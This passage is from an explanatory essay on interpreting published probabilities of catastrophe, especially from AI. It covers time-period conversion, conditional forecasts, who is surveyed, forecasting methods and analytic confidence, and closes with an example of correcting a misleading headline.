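How wide a range can be and still be useful depends on the decision. The rule that an operator must approve every drone attack was worth its cost if the risk was above 0.04%. An adviser whose range is 1% to 20% can recommend the rule without choosing a single number, because the whole range is above that threshold. If her range runs from one in a million to 10%, she can't use it to decide whether to recommend the rule, because the threshold falls inside it.

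She then needs another rule for deciding. She could act on the highest figure in her range, but she would then act like someone who is sure the risk is 10%. Anyone who persuaded her to include a more alarming theory could also change her decision. She could take an average, but then she is using a single number after all. Or she could treat buying and refusing as equally acceptable, which leaves the decision to something other than her estimate of the risk.

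Wide ranges can also make people turn down a certain profit. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an AI agent will break into a bank next year at 30% to 70%. One bet wins her $15 if this happens and loses her $10 if it doesn't. A second bet has the same stakes but wins if the break-in doesn't happen. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if she judges each bet by the least favorable probability in her range, each has an expected loss of $2.50, and she will refuse both if someone offers them separately. She can avoid this if she knows both offers are coming and considers them together, but governments often have to decide on one safety measure before they know what the next will be.

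## How to read a published probability of catastrophe

Most people see a probability of catastrophe in a headline, which has room for the number but not for the question the forecasters answered. A reader can recover most of what is missing by asking eight questions:

1. What event is it about? Otherwise she may mistake a forecast of fifty deaths for a forecast of extinction.
2. By when? A 10% risk over ten years is much greater than a 10% risk over a century.
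3. On what conditions? Some probabilities assume that superintelligence exists, and will be too high for someone who doubts that it ever will.
4. Whose estimate is it, and how did the organizers choose those people? A room full of worried people will give a worried answer.
5. By what method? A guess and a measurement look equally solid once both are percentages.
6. How widely do others differ? A median can hide the fact that few people agree with it.
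7. What evidence would change it? An old estimate may leave out events that the forecasters themselves would now consider important.
8. What decision is it for? An estimate that helps with one decision can mislead people who use it for another.

Checking whether two estimates concern the same event before comparing their methods saves work, because estimates of different events may not disagree at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets similar requirements for anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. The paper also scores various routes to catastrophe, but warns that converting the scores into probabilities requires an explicit model and evidence to support it.

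### What event, and by when

Suppose a delivery robot has a one in a million chance of injuring someone on any trip, and a company's robots make two million trips a year. The chance that at least one of those trips causes an injury is about 86%. Both figures are true, so the company can quote the chance per trip while its critics quote the chance per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in European law, under which a system's risk depends partly on its probability of causing harm.

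The same probability can also refer to very different events. In March 2026, Mantic's *Will there be a robot uprising by 2035?* showed a prediction market at 10%, which is also Samotsvety's rounded figure for AI. Samotsvety's event requires more than a million deaths in a year, whereas the "uprising" would count even if nobody were hurt, for example if a hacker made every Tesla in one city drive beyond the city limits for a day.

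Narayanan and Kapoor give another example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question only concerned graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, though the phrase suggests machines that can do anything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

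To compare estimates with different deadlines, a reader can convert them to a common period. If the yearly chance stays constant, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − chance over *n* years)^(1/*n*)

At a constant annual risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Multiplying 10% by ten gives 100%, which is too high because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice. For very small risks the error is negligible, and Samotsvety's forecasters often used this shortcut.

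| Published estimate | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid kills over a million people in a year: 0.02% in a decade | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| AI-caused extinction: 0.38% from 2022 to 2100 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| AI kills over a million people in a year: 10% in a decade | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |

The last column assumes a constant rate, which is believable for asteroids because they will cross the Earth's path about as often in 2090 as they do now. The 65% is not a forecast, because the risk from AI may change. Companies change AI systems every few months and may put far more of them in charge of machines, which could raise the risk each decade. People may also learn to control these systems, or most of the danger may come in a few years around the arrival of much more capable ones. One Samotsvety member suggested that half of this century's AI catastrophes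 would come by 2035. If so, a 10% risk over the first decade means about 20% by 2100, whereas a constant rate gives 55%.

Even if the rate is constant, the forecaster may not know what it is. Suppose she thinks the risk per decade is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, which averages 10%. Over a century, the first rate gives an 88% chance of catastrophe and the second gives about 10%, so her estimate should be 49%. This is lower than the 65% she would get from a known rate of 10%, because each decade without a catastrophe would make the lower rate more plausible.

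### On what conditions, and whose estimate

Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) gives a 69% chance, based on 22 forecasters, that governments will respond inadequately if AI kills that many people. The 69% is not the chance of the deaths themselves, which the forecasters were asked to assume. Someone who gives the deaths a 10% chance and accepts the 69% should give the two together a 6.9% chance.

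Who is asked can change an estimate even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event began, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have made people picture AI advancing without controls, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

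Professional experience doesn't guarantee good estimates either. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training improved their performance. Readers should ask what jobs forecasters hold and whether they have practiced on questions with known answers.

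### Three figures that seem to conflict

Published estimates include an 80% chance of "slaughterbots" killing people by 2035, a 10% chance of AI causing mass death within a decade, and a 0.38% chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100. The last is by far the smallest, although its deadline is the most distant. A reader might conclude that at least two of the estimates are badly wrong.

But the figures describe different events. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave the 80% for at least 50 deaths outside a military conflict. In October 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters gave the 10% for AI directly causing more than a million deaths, by any route, in one of the next ten years. The 0.38% was the superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

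One person could hold all three views. Out of 10,000 possible futures, they would expect 8,000 in which slaughterbots kill at least 50 people by 2035, 1,000 in which AI kills more than a million people in a single year within Samotsvety's decade, and 38 in which AI causes extinction by 2100. Even if all 38 extinctions came within that decade, humanity would survive in the other 962 futures where AI kills more than a million people. That is easy to believe, since a million people is only about one in 8,000 alive today.

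The laws of probability rule out some combinations of estimates. For example, nobody can consistently give AI-caused extinction within the decade a higher chance than a million deaths from AI in the same period. But the 80% and the 10% don't limit each other, because drones could kill 50 people without a larger disaster, and AI could cause a million deaths through engineered disease without any drones.

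This shows that the numbers are compatible, but not that the groups agree. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%. Someone with that view might well have thought 10% was too high a probability for a million deaths within a decade. The organizers would have to ask both groups the same question at the same time to find out whether they agree.

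### By what method

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why intelligent people's estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude. One reason is that a probability of extinction has no common-sense lower limit. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the number is between 10,000 and a billion. But one in a thousand and one in ten billion may both strike people as "very unlikely", even though the first is ten million times higher.

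Data may not narrow these estimates much. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years, which titotal tells readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the study span about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the curve over seven more. If the curve bent downward very slightly, the result could be a thousand times smaller. The slope of the curve also changed a lot during the 50 years of attacks.

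Samotsvety's forecasters had a similar problem with solar storms, which can damage power grids. They wanted to estimate the chance of another storm as strong as the one in 1859. One method, which fits a curve to recent measurements, gives 0.7% per decade. Another, which uses only the number of years since 1859, gives 11.3%. A reader who saw just one of these figures wouldn't know how much it depended on the method.

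Some forecasters treat ignorance as a reason to give a fairly high probability. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and wants to be humble, so he gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. The example helps balance Scott Alexander's warning that one in a million is a very confident claim. But Ed could have looked up Yellowstone's history, and people who disagree about a machine takeover have no such record.

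Breaking an event into steps can cause the opposite error, as Yudkowsky warned. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Trump's nomination doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was wrong, but Silver later agreed that his reasoning was wrong. He had probably ignored that success at one stage made success at the next more likely.

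titotal also suspects that people stay close to numbers they have recently seen. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, it first gave examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This may have pulled the answers down, just as asking for a percentage may pull them up. Published estimates could have the same effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear the tournament's medians will. A reader who finds the same number in several places should check whether the forecasters had read each other's work.

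titotal concludes that these estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That seems too harsh for the slaughterbots question, since forecasters will learn the answer and can improve. It is harder to dismiss for extinction, where an error of a factor of a thousand could go unnoticed.

### How much confidence a number deserves

The last four questions concern how far to trust a number and how to use it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the probability that a claim is true from an analyst's confidence that she has a sound basis for that probability. They divide confidence into three dimensions:

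- Reliability of available evidence is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how far apart sensible people's estimates could be. A narrower range means more confidence.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects her estimate to change if she studies the question further, given the time and money available. Less expected change means more confidence.

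An estimate can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Climate scientists run detailed simulations based on a lot of evidence, but different models still give quite different results. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China is speculative, and people can reasonably disagree about it, but a few more weeks of study probably wouldn't change it much.

Each dimension matters for different decisions. A government will struggle to justify harming people on weak or disputed evidence. Responsiveness matters most when officials are deciding whether to wait. In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons program, but they couldn't find the rest of the program and reported low confidence. President George W. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years from producing material for a weapon, so the analysts had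 time to keep looking.

President Barack Obama faced a different choice when deciding whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. One senior intelligence official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and another put it at 60%. Obama asked for more information, but by spring 2011 officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and the people in the compound might leave at any time. He ordered the raid. He was less certain than Bush and had weaker evidence, but he also had less to gain by waiting.

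Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials notice these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue with either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They also varied what the professionals read about the evidence, the disagreement among analysts, and whether further study could change the estimate. All three affected the professionals' judgments. The prospect of learning more had its largest effect on whether they wanted to wait. Hypothetical decisions lack the pressure of real ones, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be in a crisis.

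Samotsvety's asteroid estimate does fairly well on all three dimensions. The forecasters assumed that an asteroid like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 arrives every 300 years and has a 0.3% chance of hitting a large enough city, which gives a 0.01% chance per decade. They assumed that a 100-meter asteroid arrives every 1,000 years and has a 3% chance of hitting such a city, but that people would deflect it 66% of the time, which adds another 0.01%. Good evidence supports the arrival rates. The chance of deflection is a guess, as titotal says of such figures in general, but it doesn't matter much here, because the total would be 0.04% if people could never deflect the larger asteroid and 0.01% if they always could. More study of the arrival rates would probably change the estimate only modestly, although astronomers could still discover an asteroid on a collision course.

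The slaughterbots estimate deserves less confidence. Forecasters can study existing drones and past terrorist attacks, but they have no record of autonomous drones killing 50 people outside a war, so their estimates depend heavily on their priors. In late 2024, the mean answer to Wombat's question was about five points below the median, which suggests that some people gave much lower answers than the rest. The median then rose from 68% to 80% in about a year. Forecasters may have learned something, or different people may have joined, but either way the median will probably move again.

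Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and draw a wide range of opinion. But the estimates may do well on responsiveness, meaning that new information would change them little, since eight weeks of argument hardly changed what the Forecasting Research Institute's participants believed. An official told only that confidence was "low" might therefore wait for better evidence that isn't coming soon.

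### An optimist at 15%

Even a precise number can mean different things to different people. Lina Khan called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, which bewildered experts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Khan may have been comparing herself with AI researchers who give much higher figures. An airline regulator used to risks of one in ten million per flight would find 15% terrifying.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They would rather drop the numbers, but replacing "15%" with "a serious risk" would make people disagree even more about what was meant, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did over such phrases. A reader can instead compare the number with the threshold for a particular decision, without deciding whether 15% is optimistic.

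She also has to check that the estimate is for the risk relevant to the decision. The army's rule that an operator must approve every drone attack was worth adopting if there was more than a 0.04% chance that its own 10,000 drones would kill a million people. Samotsvety's 10% is far above that threshold, but it covers every AI system in the world and every way that AI could kill. The rule would be worth adopting if the army's drones accounted for a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1%, but not if they accounted for a thousandth, or 0.01%.

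### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "Killer robots have 80% chance of wiping us out by 2035, experts warn", and its only source is the Metaculus question about slaughterbots.

The event is at least 50 deaths, not the end of humanity, and it excludes military conflicts. The forecasters are volunteers on a website that anyone can join, so "experts" is unjustified, and they were answering a question, not issuing a warning. The headline also gives no hint that the estimate dates from October 2025 or that it had recently changed. An editor could correct all this with a longer headline and one sentence below it:

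"Volunteer forecasters see 80% chance that killer drones will claim at least 50 lives outside war by 2035"

"The median estimate on the website Metaculus in October 2025 was up from 68% in late 2024."
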